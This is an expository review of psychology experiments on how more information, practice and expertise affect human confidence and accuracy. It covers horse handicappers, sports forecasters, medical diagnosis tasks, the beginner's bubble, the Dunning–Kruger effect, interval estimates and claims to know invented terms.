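Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described an experiment in which eight experienced handicappers, people who predict the order in which horses will finish, judged 40 races. According to Heuer's chapter, each handicapper was shown a list of 88 facts found on a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since its last race. They chose the five facts they would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would want if they could have more. Slovic then gave them real data from past races, with anything that could identify the horses removed. They predicted the first five places in each race four times, once at each level of information, and stated their confidence each time.

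*Additional information*, a chapter of online notes on decision-making, gives the main figures:

| Facts about each horse | Winners correctly picked | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | Over 30% |

The handicappers did better than the 10% they would have got by guessing among the ten horses in each race. With five facts, they were almost perfectly calibrated. With 40, they were no more accurate but were overconfident by at least 13 points.

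Although average accuracy stayed flat, three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. But picking 17% of winners in 40 races means picking about seven, so a change of two or three winners could easily be luck. The rise in confidence is more reliable because it happened to all eight. If each handicapper's confidence had been as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of all eight becoming more confident would have been 1 in 256.

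The extra facts may have added little because they overlapped with the first five, which the handicappers considered most useful. In the passage that Big Al (2020) reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic also reports that the handicappers judged races a second time and often ranked the horses differently. They were less consistent when they had more information, changing the predicted winner and any of the five places more often and moving the horses further in the rankings.

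Inconsistency can cancel out the value of extra facts. In an invented example, a judge's forecasts would correlate 0.40 with the results if the judge used five facts perfectly, and 0.45 with 40 facts. If judges weight the facts correctly on average but apply those weights unevenly, the correlation is multiplied by their consistency, measured from 0 to 1. With consistency of 0.90 for five facts and 0.80 for 40, the correlation is 0.36 in both cases. A handicapper who notices the better information but not the growing inconsistency will become more confident but no more accurate.

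In three studies reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found that more information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. They offer a similar explanation, suggesting that people fail to allow for the mental limits that keep them from using the extra information well.

The psychologist Art Markman describes one of these studies in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew a lot about college football predicted the results of games without knowing which teams were playing. They made their first prediction after seeing six statistics about each team, such as average yards gained per game, and predicted again after every six more until they had seen 30. They were right about 63% of the time at first and 67% at the end, while their confidence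 rose from about 68% to 79%.

Here the extra information may have helped a little, since accuracy rose by four points. But confidence rose by 11, so the gap between them grew from 5 points to 12. Markman's explanation is that people combine individual statistics into general impressions, such as how good a team's passing is. As the statistics accumulate and some of them conflict, people can more easily pick the ones that fit the story they already favour. This is the one-sided search for reasons described earlier, though these figures alone can't show whether people searched this way or merely overrated their ability to combine 30 numbers.

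### Knowing the names of the teams

Extra information can also reduce accuracy. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half also saw the teams' names. Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident and believed the names improved their predictions. But people who knew the names were less accurate because they relied less on the statistics.

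One reason was that they tended to back familiar teams against the odds. For example, a fan who sees only that one team has the better record and leads by ten points at half-time will probably pick that team. If the fan also knows that the other team is famous, its reputation may seem to matter more than the score. In a final experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

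Hall and colleagues compared separate groups, one that saw team names and one that didn't, so their result doesn't depend on asking the same person for a new confidence rating after every instalment. Their experiment is also more relevant to expertise than the others, because a name is only useful to someone who already knows something about the team. Fans who saw the names used their background knowledge and gave it too much weight. However, they were not professional forecasters, and the half-time score is an unusually good predictor. Background knowledge might do more good than harm in a field without such a strong competing cue.

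*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports a similar effect in 19 experiments in which 10,895 participants made predictions about professional sports. Thinking about the details of a game led people to give less weight to the most useful information for predicting it. This suggests that a judge can be distracted from the best evidence even without learning new facts.

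### Five minutes of medical information

Hong and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of a case from knowledge of a subject. They asked 86 American undergraduates to diagnose imaginary patients with diseases such as measles and meningitis. The students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages, beginning with vague symptoms such as a fever. After each stage, they chose one of four diseases and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%.

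The students also differed in how much they could learn about the diseases. One group of 30 had no help. Another 27 students studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes before they began. The remaining 29 had the sheet throughout and could consult it whenever they liked. In the first experiment, which covered six patients, average confidence exceeded accuracy by the following amounts:

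| Group | First symptoms | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 12 points | 14 points | 23 points |
| Sheet for five minutes beforehand | 26 points | 36 points | 37 points |
| Sheet throughout | 6 points | 8 points | 3 points |

Across all the students, the gap grew from 15 points to 21 as they learned more about each patient. Oskamp's study would suggest such an increase, but this one was small enough to be due to chance. The students' accuracy didn't reliably improve, even though the later symptoms were meant to make the diagnosis easier.

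The differences between the groups were much clearer. After the researchers adjusted for differences between students and between patients, the group that had studied the sheet for five minutes was 16 points more overconfident than the group without a sheet. Its diagnostic accuracy was also 9 points lower, so higher confidence accounted for only about 7 points of the increase in overconfidence.

In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed six more patients, and this time they could choose after each stage whether to see more symptoms. The groups no longer differed reliably in accuracy, but the gap was still 12 points larger in the five-minute group than in the group without a sheet. After the first symptoms, the five-minute group asked to see more in 42% of cases, against 60% in each of the other groups.

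The students stayed in their original groups for the second experiment, so it is not an independent confirmation of the first. If the five-minute group happened to include unusually confident people, they would have affected both results. Hong and colleagues also registered their hypotheses only after collecting and analysing the data. And the students who kept the sheet could look things up while they worked. Their smaller gap is good evidence that a reference sheet helps, but we can't conclude much from it about people who know a lot of medicine from memory.

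The second experiment raises a problem for studying this subject outside the laboratory. If confident people stop looking for information early, people who have studied a case for a long time may be those who were less sure to begin with. They may also be better judges. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people who collected more information before estimating a quantity also made better estimates. Comparing people who read a lot with people who read a little could miss an effect of reading on overconfidence, because the two groups differ in other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding how much each person reads.

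### Why the form of the question matters

Peterson and Pitz (1986) found the opposite of Oskamp's result in an experiment reported in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*. They asked some people for single best guesses of a set of quantities and others for 90% ranges. The ranges were too narrow, as in most such studies. But when people had more information, their predictions were more accurate and their ranges were wider, and both changes reduced overconfidence.

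Widening the ranges was an improvement, because these people's original ranges had been much too narrow. The change is still strange, since someone who knows more about a quantity should usually be able to narrow down its value, as a doctor can after a blood test.

Peterson and Pitz (1988), in *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information*, reported four experiments that help reconcile earlier findings. They distinguished people's confidence that a particular prediction is correct from their uncertainty about the value being predicted, and found that more information increased both. They suggest that when people think about what might happen, each fact can bring to mind another possible outcome, but when people evaluate a prediction they have already made, they use the facts to judge whether it is right.

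The same information can make someone less certain about how large a number will be but more certain about whether it will rise. Suppose an analyst knows only that a company's revenue was $50 million last year. Starting from that figure, the analyst estimates that next year's revenue will be between $45 million and $55 million. The analyst then learns that the company has opened a new factory, lost a large customer and raised its prices. The factory could raise revenue a lot and the lost customer could reduce it a lot, so the analyst might widen the range to between $35 million and $65 million. But if the question is whether revenue will rise, the analyst may decide that it will, count the factory and the higher prices as good reasons, and become more confident.

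This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. Oskamp's judges, Slovic's handicappers and the football experts all rated their confidence in answers they had chosen, and their confidence rose. It also fits the naïve sampling model, because if extra facts bring more cases to mind, ranges should become wider and contain the truth more often. But the handicappers never gave ranges, so their experiment can't show whether extra facts would have made those ranges wider.

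The 1988 experiments also suggest that studies exaggerate the rise in confidence when they give people information in instalments. Peterson and Pitz found that information raised confidence more when the same people made predictions with different amounts of it than when separate groups did. People who have just received six more statistics can see that they know more than before, and may feel that they ought to report more confidence. Someone who gets all the statistics at once has no earlier rating to raise. *Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance* found that relevant information had only small effects on confidence, in the expected direction, but the study had little statistical power to detect them. The 20-point rise in Oskamp's study is therefore a poor guide to how much more confident one person will be than another who has less information.

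### From one case to a career

Reading more of one file doesn't teach a judge how other cases ended, which is the main thing that years in a field could add. So we can't use these experiments to determine whether veterans are more overconfident than beginners. They do show how a veteran might become overconfident about a particular case. If experienced people collect more material on each case than beginners do, that alone could make them more overconfident.

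The handicappers and the football experts knew their sports well, but both groups became more confident than their accuracy justified, so experience evidently doesn't prevent overconfidence. Neither experiment compared them with novices, who might have done better or worse. The handicappers were well calibrated with five facts and most overconfident with 40, which is much closer to the full chart they normally use. Their good calibration with five facts is therefore weak evidence that the racetrack had taught them how far to trust themselves. Their overconfidence is especially striking because people who bet on horses learn within minutes whether they were right.

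According to Heuer's chapter, analysts who assess whether a military division is ready for combat follow agreed rules, so complete and accurate data improve their judgments. Analysts who forecast a foreign government's behaviour depend much more on their own ideas of how that country works. More reports may add detail without correcting those ideas, and the analysts then become more confident because so much material seems to support their conclusion. This suggests that experience would have to improve those ideas to make forecasts more accurate. A career could do that, but Heuer notes that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback. Even when an event they predicted happens, they often can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

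Solved cases are one way to supply that feedback. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, expected that studying a few of them would make people overconfident. In their first experiment, people spent five minutes studying ten handwriting samples, half by Europeans and half by Americans, and then tried to identify the origin of ten new ones. Those who saw the first ten labeled were right 77.0% of the time and 74.5% confident, while those who saw them unlabeled were right 53.3% of the time and 64.5% confident. The solved examples made people more confident, more accurate and better calibrated. But when people used price charts to predict whether shares would rise or fall, those who had seen solved examples were right 49.3% of the time, about chance, and were still 64.3% confident.

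## Experiments that follow people as they learn a task

People can gain both skill and confidence as they judge one case after another and find out each result. Researchers who record both at every step can see when confidence starts to rise faster than skill.

### The beginner's bubble

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies. In four of them, people learned to make a judgment from several imperfect clues. In one version, they diagnosed invented "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms, so nobody could have relevant experience. According to Park's *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, people made 60 judgments, said each time how likely they were to be right, and found out immediately whether they were.

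Participants were slightly underconfident at first. Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse* gives figures from an article Sanchez and Dunning wrote about the work for managers. At the start, people were 50% confident and 55% right. After a few more correct diagnoses, they were 73% confident but still less than 60% right. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the "beginner's bubble".

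Confidence then stopped rising for a while as accuracy slowly improved, but later confidence rose again. By Park's account, overconfidence grew instead of fading, even though people had seen dozens of results by then. Readers can easily miss this last stage. Dunning co-wrote an essay about the experiment, and the passage in HotAir's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022) ends with confidence levelling off nearer to people's real ability, which makes it seem that practice solved the problem.

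Park also reports that confidence followed almost the same path in all six versions of the experiment (four originals and two repeats), although accuracy varied between them. Paying people to report their confidence accurately didn't change the pattern. Confidence seems to have depended more on how many cases people had judged than on how well they had judged them. Incomplete feedback can't explain this pattern, because everyone saw the result of every judgment.

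### Theories built on a few cases

Sanchez and Dunning trace the bubble to theories that people form after very few cases and trust too much. A false theory can easily fit a few cases by chance. In an invented example, half of all patients are sick, and a beginner checks each patient for six symptoms. Half of all patients have any given symptom, and none of the symptoms is related to the disease. After four patients, there is a 55% chance that at least one symptom has matched the diagnosis perfectly, appearing in every sick patient and no healthy one, or the reverse. After ten patients, the chance is about 1%.

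So a beginner who looks for a rule after four patients will often find one that fits all four but is worthless. The rule will fail on later patients, which would explain why confidence stalls. Its second rise is harder to explain. People's theories had improved by then, but their confidence apparently rose more than the improvement justified.

The order of the cases can also affect confidence. In two experiments published in the journal *Memory* in 2026, Cate, Jordan and Sanson told people that many kanji, the characters used in Japanese writing, look like what they mean. People then guessed the meanings of a series of kanji, some starting with those that most resembled their meanings and working towards the hardest, and others going in the opposite order. Those who started with the easy ones thought they had done better and were more confident that they could handle future tasks that involved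 reading kanji, such as understanding a recipe. Beginners may get the same boost in confidence if their first cases happen to be easy or if their course puts the easy material first.

People can even gain confidence without practising. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* reports that people became more confident they could land a plane in an emergency after watching a three-minute video of a pilot doing it. Like the students who studied a sheet of symptoms for five minutes, they had become slightly more familiar with the subject but had gained very little skill.

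### Financial knowledge by age

In their other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by comparing how people of different ages rated their own financial literacy. Self-ratings rose steeply among young adults, then levelled off until late adulthood, when they rose again. Actual financial knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age.

This pattern closely resembles the one in the disease task, but the evidence is weaker. A comparison between age groups can't separate the effects of learning from differences between generations. Age is also an imperfect measure of study, since many people grow older without studying finance. And people rated their knowledge in general instead of giving the probability that each answer was right, so we can't subtract accuracy from confidence to measure overconfidence.

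### Anagrams for double or quits

The disease task posed the same kind of problem throughout, whereas Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, studied what happens when a task gets harder. They had 410 people in Paris and Montreal, most of them students, solve anagrams for money. Participants first did nine easy training rounds of six anagrams each, and passed if they solved at least 36 of the 54. Those who passed could take their winnings or try a harder middle level, and then a high level, for bigger prizes. Those who went on and failed got less than if they had stopped.

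People stated their chances of passing each level before they started and again after four rounds. Those who went on to the middle level did so a third time at the end of training. On average they underestimated their chances in training, which 87% of them passed, and greatly overestimated their chances at the harder levels. The published figures show how the people who went on to the middle level fared:

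| Speed in the first four rounds | Went on | Passed the middle level | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest third | 117 | 55 | 47% |
| Middle third | 103 | 25 | 24% |
| Slowest third | 55 | 5 | 9% |

After nine rounds of practice, these three groups no longer differed reliably in confidence, although the fastest were about five times as likely to pass as the slowest. About half of the participants could not choose how steeply the difficulty would rise. Those in this half who went on were 58% confident of passing the middle level, but 37% passed.

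People did respond to their results. Their confidence fell over the first four rounds, when they solved fewer anagrams each time, and recovered later in training. But the recovery was partly misguided. Among people with otherwise similar results, each extra round someone needed to reach 36 anagrams was associated with 2.4 points more confidence about passing the middle level and an 11.5-point lower chance of passing it. People who barely reached 36 seem to have been encouraged by reaching it, when they should have been worried by how long it took.

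Levy-Garboua and colleagues conclude that people learn to be overconfident faster than they learn their true ability. This describes the slowest group reasonably well, since their confidence recovered sharply in the second half of training, but it fits the average participant less well. People were already overconfident about the harder levels before the first round, and once the researchers allowed for differences in ability, those who went on ended training about as confident as they had begun. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that overconfidence can persist through practice than that practice causes it.

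### A model of the doubtful learner

Levy-Garboua and colleagues explain these results with a model of people as "intuitive Bayesians". A Bayesian learner combines an existing belief with new evidence, weighting each by its reliability. In the model, people start with a rough estimate of their chances and adjust it slowly as they see how many anagrams they solve. The researchers estimate that the evidence from the first four rounds had only about a sixth as much weight as people's initial guess about the middle level, and the evidence from all nine rounds had about half as much.

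The model also includes an error that comes from doubt. People who expect to succeed but aren't sure can easily imagine failing, and they lower their estimate too far because they treat that thought as evidence. People who should expect to fail can imagine succeeding, so they raise theirs. In the slowest third, only 4% of people eventually passed the middle level, but after four rounds they put their chances at 45%. The model reproduces that 45% if people give 57% of the weight to a realistic estimate of 4% and 43% to the thought of certain success. In the fastest third, 98% passed the training level, but they put their chances at only 79%, as if they had given 19% of the weight to the thought of certain failure.

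This also explains why people learn slowly. When bad results persuade someone that they will probably fail, they begin to doubt that, and imagining success keeps their confidence too high. Their next estimate starts from this inflated confidence, so the error lasts. People also treat the imagined outcome as information, which makes them surer of whatever estimate they reach. This is how the model produces overprecision.

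The model is ingenious but has limited support. Levy-Garboua and colleagues worked out the weight of the imagined outcome from the same gaps it is supposed to explain, without separately measuring what people imagined. They count the model's prediction of the hard–easy effect in its favour, but this is a weak test because Merkle proved that almost any judge will show that effect. They also didn't ask for ranges, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about overprecision. The best support for the model is that people changed their estimates in sensible directions but not by enough.

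### People who know some science

Surveys like these don't follow people as they learn, but researchers can use them to compare people who know a little with people who know more. In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, Lackner, Francisco and colleagues (2023) used four large surveys from Europe and the United States that span 30 years. Respondents judged whether statements about science were true or false, or answered "don't know". Lackner and colleagues treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence, since the person could have chosen "don't know". By this measure, overconfidence was greatest among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science.

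*A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019), an early version of the work, covered 84,469 interviews in 34 countries, with up to 13 questions in each. People who got very few questions right mostly answered "don't know". As scores rose, "don't know" answers fell faster than right answers increased, so wrong answers became more common. Francisco and colleagues found this pattern in every country.

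The true-or-false format alone could produce some of this pattern. Someone who knows no science but guesses at all 13 statements will get six or seven right by luck. That score counts as intermediate knowledge, and the six or seven wrong answers make the person look about as overconfident as the measure allows. Someone equally ignorant who answers "don't know" each time will score zero and show no overconfidence. Ignorant people who guess will therefore usually fall in the middle group and hardly ever in the bottom one.

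As a further check, the researchers ran a new survey and used two direct measures of confidence, which also rose faster than knowledge. These results are reported in *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese laboratory where the project was based. The release adds that the researchers' indirect measure may not suit surveys that penalize wrong answers heavily. It also says the work doesn't show cause and effect, so although the finding fits the beginner's bubble, it doesn't show that learning some science made anyone overconfident.

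### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Many people would explain all these results by the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999. They found that people who do worst on a test overestimate their performance the most, while those who do best tend to underestimate theirs slightly. In a 2025 talk (published as Patton and Dunning, 2026, *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*), Dunning gave the example of about 1,100 medical trainees who had just finished a placement in obstetrics and gynaecology. Those who got Ds and Fs in the final exam thought they had earned a B or a B minus. Dunning argues that people need the same knowledge to recognize a bad answer as to give a good one, so those who lack it can't tell that their answers are wrong.

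Critics reply that luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose every student in a class has the same ability and correctly expects to get six out of ten on a quiz. Some will be unlucky and get four, and others will be lucky and get eight. If a researcher sorts them by score, the low scorers will seem overconfident by two questions and the high scorers underconfident by two, though all of them judged their ability correctly. On a second quiz, both groups would average six, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

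The same problem arises in research on whether confidence helps people learn. A 2007 study found that highly overconfident children improved more on a memory task. But a child who happens to remember few words the first time will look overconfident and will probably do better next time anyway. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, Mengqi Hu and colleagues raised some children's confidence and lowered others', and found no difference between the two groups in how their performance changed.

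Dunning answers that researchers have long known how to correct for this kind of noise and have applied the corrections to the effect. One correction is to sort people by their scores on one test and compare their self-estimates with their scores on another. This would remove the apparent effect in the example of the equally able students. If weak students still overestimate themselves after this correction, bad luck on the test can't be the reason.

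Weak performers might overestimate themselves without being especially blind to their faults. Anyone with only a rough idea of their own ability has reason to guess near the average, which is too high for the weakest people and too low for the strongest. Levy-Garboua and colleagues likewise attribute this pattern to the hard–easy effect, since a test that is easy for a skilled person is hard for an unskilled one. They also cite research by Miller and Geraci in which weak students overestimated themselves more than strong ones but were less confident in their estimates, which suggests the weak students had some idea that they might be wrong.

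The effect also seems to conflict with the beginner's bubble, because people who knew nothing about the zombie diseases were not overconfident. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) separates "rank beginners", who have learned nothing yet, from "experienced beginners", who have learned a little. The medical trainees with failing grades were at the bottom of their class, but they had completed a placement, so they belong with the experienced beginners.

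A curve that circulates online as "the Dunning–Kruger effect" mixes up the two findings. It shows confidence shooting up after a little learning, collapsing as people discover how much they don't know, and then climbing steadily until they become experts who know exactly how good they are. Kruger and Dunning compared people with different scores and didn't follow anyone as they learned. The early peak looks more like the beginner's bubble, but in the experiments on that bubble, confidence paused or dipped instead of collapsing. Neither line of research supports the end of the curve. Nobody in the disease experiments became an expert, and when confidence rose again late in the task, people became more overconfident.

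### Longer periods of learning

Sixty diagnoses are very little practice compared with a career. Overconfidence was still growing towards the end of the task, and over thousands more cases it might have kept growing, levelled off or disappeared. The learners also had to invent their own theories, whereas a medical student learns rules that others have tested on many patients, so good teaching might prevent much of this overconfidence. But few professionals get an immediate and accurate result after every judgment, as these learners did, so they may find it harder to correct a bad theory.

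People can leave a career, as they could leave the anagram game. Levy-Garboua and colleagues found that, among people who had passed the training level, the more confident were more likely to go on to the middle level. But once the researchers accounted for performance, confidence did not help predict who would pass the middle level. If careers work similarly, confident people will stay and doubtful ones will leave, whatever their ability. Veterans could then be more overconfident than beginners even if nobody's confidence had changed.

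Park summarizes a study by Hoffman and Burks in which working truck drivers estimated how many miles they drove each week. Their estimates rose at first with experience and then fell, while the miles they actually drove kept increasing. This suggests experience eventually narrowed the gap between estimated and actual miles, though the data don't cover enough years to rule out a second rise like the one in the disease task.

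Formal education may have a more lasting effect. In the same talk, Dunning described a study of students taking a course in psychology and law. At the start and end of the semester, the researchers asked them whether they knew various legal concepts, including some the researchers had made up. By the end, 83% claimed some knowledge of the invented concepts, far more than in a comparison class, and part of the effect remained two years later. The students had presumably also learned a good deal of real psychology and law, but they had become worse at recognizing what they had never been taught.

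## Tests that compare experts with novices

Following someone from beginner to expert takes years, so researchers usually compare experts with novices instead. But the two groups often differ in age, education and much else, and experts find the same questions easier, so a fair comparison has to account for both problems.

### Ranges from students and IT professionals

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, dealt with the differences between groups by making each group the experts on half of the questions and the novices on the other half. They gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals from companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Twenty questions were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego. The other 20 were about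 the IT industry, such as how many personal computers manufacturers shipped in 2001.

For each question, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. The researchers told them to expect about four misses in 40, but both groups missed more than half the time. Half of the questions in each set asked for percentages and half for quantities, which produced slightly different results:

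| | Percentage questions | Quantity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' hit rate | 44% | 43% |
| Novices' hit rate | 41% | 36% |
| Were experts' ranges better centred? | Yes | Yes |
| Were experts' ranges narrower? | Yes | Not reliably |

On the percentage questions, experts were overconfident by 46 points and novices by 49, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The professionals had a higher hit rate than the students on both sets of these questions, even the set about the students' own university. If the researchers had asked only about IT, they might have concluded that expertise improves calibration, when the professionals were simply better at the task or more careful.

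Experts and novices had similar hit rates because two differences offset each other. Experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, which lowered it. A range contains the true value if its midpoint is off by no more than half the range's width. In an invented example, the true figure is 50%, a novice says "20% to 40%" and an expert says "35% to 45%". The novice's midpoint is off by 20 points and the expert's by only 10, but the expert's range is half as wide, so both miss. If expertise halves every error and every width, the hit rate doesn't change.

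The experts narrowed their ranges by about enough to cancel the benefit of their more accurate estimates. If their errors had been half as large as the novices' and their ranges just as wide, their hit rate would have risen from 41% to about 72%, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

The naïve sampling model predicts this result, because people who rely on a few remembered cases give ranges that are too narrow however much they know. McKenzie and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier work by Yaniv and Dean Foster, that people want their ranges to be informative as well as correct. One estimate of a house's selling price might be $480,000 to $520,000, and another $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second estimate is right, but many buyers would have found the first more useful. A client can see immediately that a range is narrow, but has to collect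 many ranges and their outcomes to learn whether an expert's 90% ranges are right 90% of the time. Experts may therefore get more encouragement to be precise than to be calibrated. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

On the quantity questions, the experts' hit rate was reliably higher, mainly because the students did especially badly on IT, where they made large errors but gave narrower ranges than the professionals. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers was the cause. The right answers to the IT questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. Someone with no idea whether American businesses spent $2 billion or $200 billion on software in a year needs an enormous range to be 90% sure, and may hesitate to give one.

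McKenzie and colleagues therefore regard the experts' advantage on these questions as an exception. Their explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. Experts had slightly higher hit rates on both kinds of question, so expertise may well improve calibration a little, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it makes calibration worse.

The experts in this study knew the subject but had little practice at the task. Students know a lot about their university, but they rarely have to estimate how many of their classmates are local. An admissions officer who forecasts enrolment every year might do better, though earlier work by Russo and Schoemaker gives little reason to expect it. They asked professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management for 90% and 95% ranges about their own fields, and typically found hit rates of 40% to 60%. They had no novices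 for comparison, but a study of currency forecasters found no difference in hit rates between professionals and amateurs.

### What people expect from experts

Clients could accept experts' narrow ranges if they knew how often the correct answer falls outside them. To find out what people expect, McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to 136 other students at the same university and asked them to predict the results.

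| | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75% | 44% |
| Novices | 48% | 41% |

The students were nearly right about novices but overrated experts by 31 points. They also correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. Perhaps they assumed that experts do everything better and didn't notice that narrower ranges are less likely to contain the truth. Or they may have noticed this but thought the experts' more accurate midpoints would more than make up for it.

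The students expected fellow students to get 7.3 out of ten questions right about the university, a topic on which students were the experts. McKenzie and colleagues infer that experts also expect too much of experts. But the students predicted other students' scores, not their own, and the researchers did not ask the IT professionals for predictions.

Russo and Schoemaker describe an American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales before it built a factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet the demand. The marketing staff may still have known more about sales than anyone else in the company, so the planners would have done better to use the middle of the range as their estimate and build a factory that could cope with sales well outside the range.

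### Confidence in wrong answers

The ranges experts give show whether they are too sure overall, but not whether they know which of their answers to doubt. Han and Dunning's *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares specialists in climate science, psychological statistics and investment with nonspecialists. Both groups answered questions about the field and said how sure they were of each answer.

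*‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* (Dinerstein, 2024), a commentary for the advocacy group the American Council on Science and Health, gives some of the questions. One was whether air temperatures have risen by about 3.1°C in the past 100 years, a figure that is far too high. Another was whether a *p*-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect, has a 3% chance of being true. It actually means that there would be a 3% chance of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true, but the mistake is common even among people who use statistics in their work.

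The specialists were less overconfident overall and surer of their right answers. But they were as confident as other people in their wrong answers, or more so. An invented example shows how all this can be true at once:

| | Novice | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 75% | 85% |
| Confidence when wrong | 70% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 73% | 83% |
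| Confidence–accuracy gap | 13 points | 3 points |

This specialist makes half as many mistakes as the novice and has a much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, but a client has less warning when the specialist is wrong.

Specialists can be surer of their wrong answers than novices are without being overconfident. Suppose a specialist is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer, while a novice is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are calibrated, but the specialist is 20 points surer of the wrong answers. People who can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones should apply their overall success rate to all of them, and a specialist's rate is higher. The confidence in wrong answers is therefore better evidence of low resolution than of overconfidence. It suggests that these specialists' knowledge did little to help them recognize their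 own mistakes.

The hard–easy effect could also explain the specialists' smaller overall gap. Dinerstein reports that when the researchers allowed for difficulty, the specialists were no longer better calibrated and showed "greater overconfidence than citizens". If that is right, it is the most direct evidence from these comparisons that expertise can raise confidence more than accuracy.

The result needs careful interpretation because no method adjusts perfectly for difficulty. Researchers could give specialists harder questions than novices, so that each group finds its own set equally hard. But the specialists' set would then include many questions that mislead specialists in particular, such as the one about the *p*-value. Almost anyone looks overconfident on questions chosen because people get them wrong, so this comparison could make specialists look more overconfident than they would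 on typical questions in their field.

Dinerstein reported that identifying experts by years of experience instead of by titles and degrees made no difference. One suggested explanation for the specialists' confidence is that exams reward right answers and often don't punish wrong ones, so people who have passed many exams have learned to answer even when they aren't sure. This could explain why they guess, but it is less clear why they would believe their guesses, and these comparisons didn't test the explanation.

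### Claiming to know invented terms

Psychologists also test whether people recognize the limits of their knowledge by asking them about things that don't exist. They call it "overclaiming" when someone claims to know one. They don't need to check whether the person is right, because nobody can know what an invented term means.

In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning published several studies of overclaiming in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people in one study rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and three were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The Irish Times' *Your Money* reports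 that 93% of participants claimed some knowledge of at least one invented term.

The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about invented financial terms, even after the researchers allowed for how much they actually knew. The same was true in biology, literature, philosophy and geography. Because people might have been trying to impress them, the researchers warned 49 participants in another study that some of the terms were invented. Those who rated their own knowledge highly were still more likely to claim to know invented terms such as "meta-toxins".

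These results show that feeling like an expert goes together with overclaiming. To test whether the feeling causes it, the researchers gave some people an easy quiz about famous American cities, others a very hard quiz about obscure places, and a third group no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, though it can't have taught them much. They then claimed more knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Some may have half remembered the real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington, but the researchers assigned the quizzes at random, so this can't explain the easy quiz's effect.

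Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined the results of 17 of their own studies and found that the more someone knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this finding, as did an experiment that varied people's expertise. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who considered themselves experts, who were otherwise the most likely to overclaim. Atir and colleagues describe the protective effect of knowledge as modest.

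They also found that knowledgeable people judge more automatically whether they know a term, while less knowledgeable people are more likely to think it over, which may make their judgments less accurate. Someone who considers the words "annualized" and "credit" can easily work out what "annualized credit" might mean and may then mistake this guess for a memory, whereas a banker may notice that the term is unfamiliar.

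Study makes people feel more expert, which increases overclaiming, but it also gives them real knowledge, which reduces it. A short course could easily raise the feeling of expertise more than the knowledge. Atir and Dunning's *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students in a comparison class. The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about these terms, even with incentives. The psychology and law students who claimed to know invented legal concepts were part of the same research.

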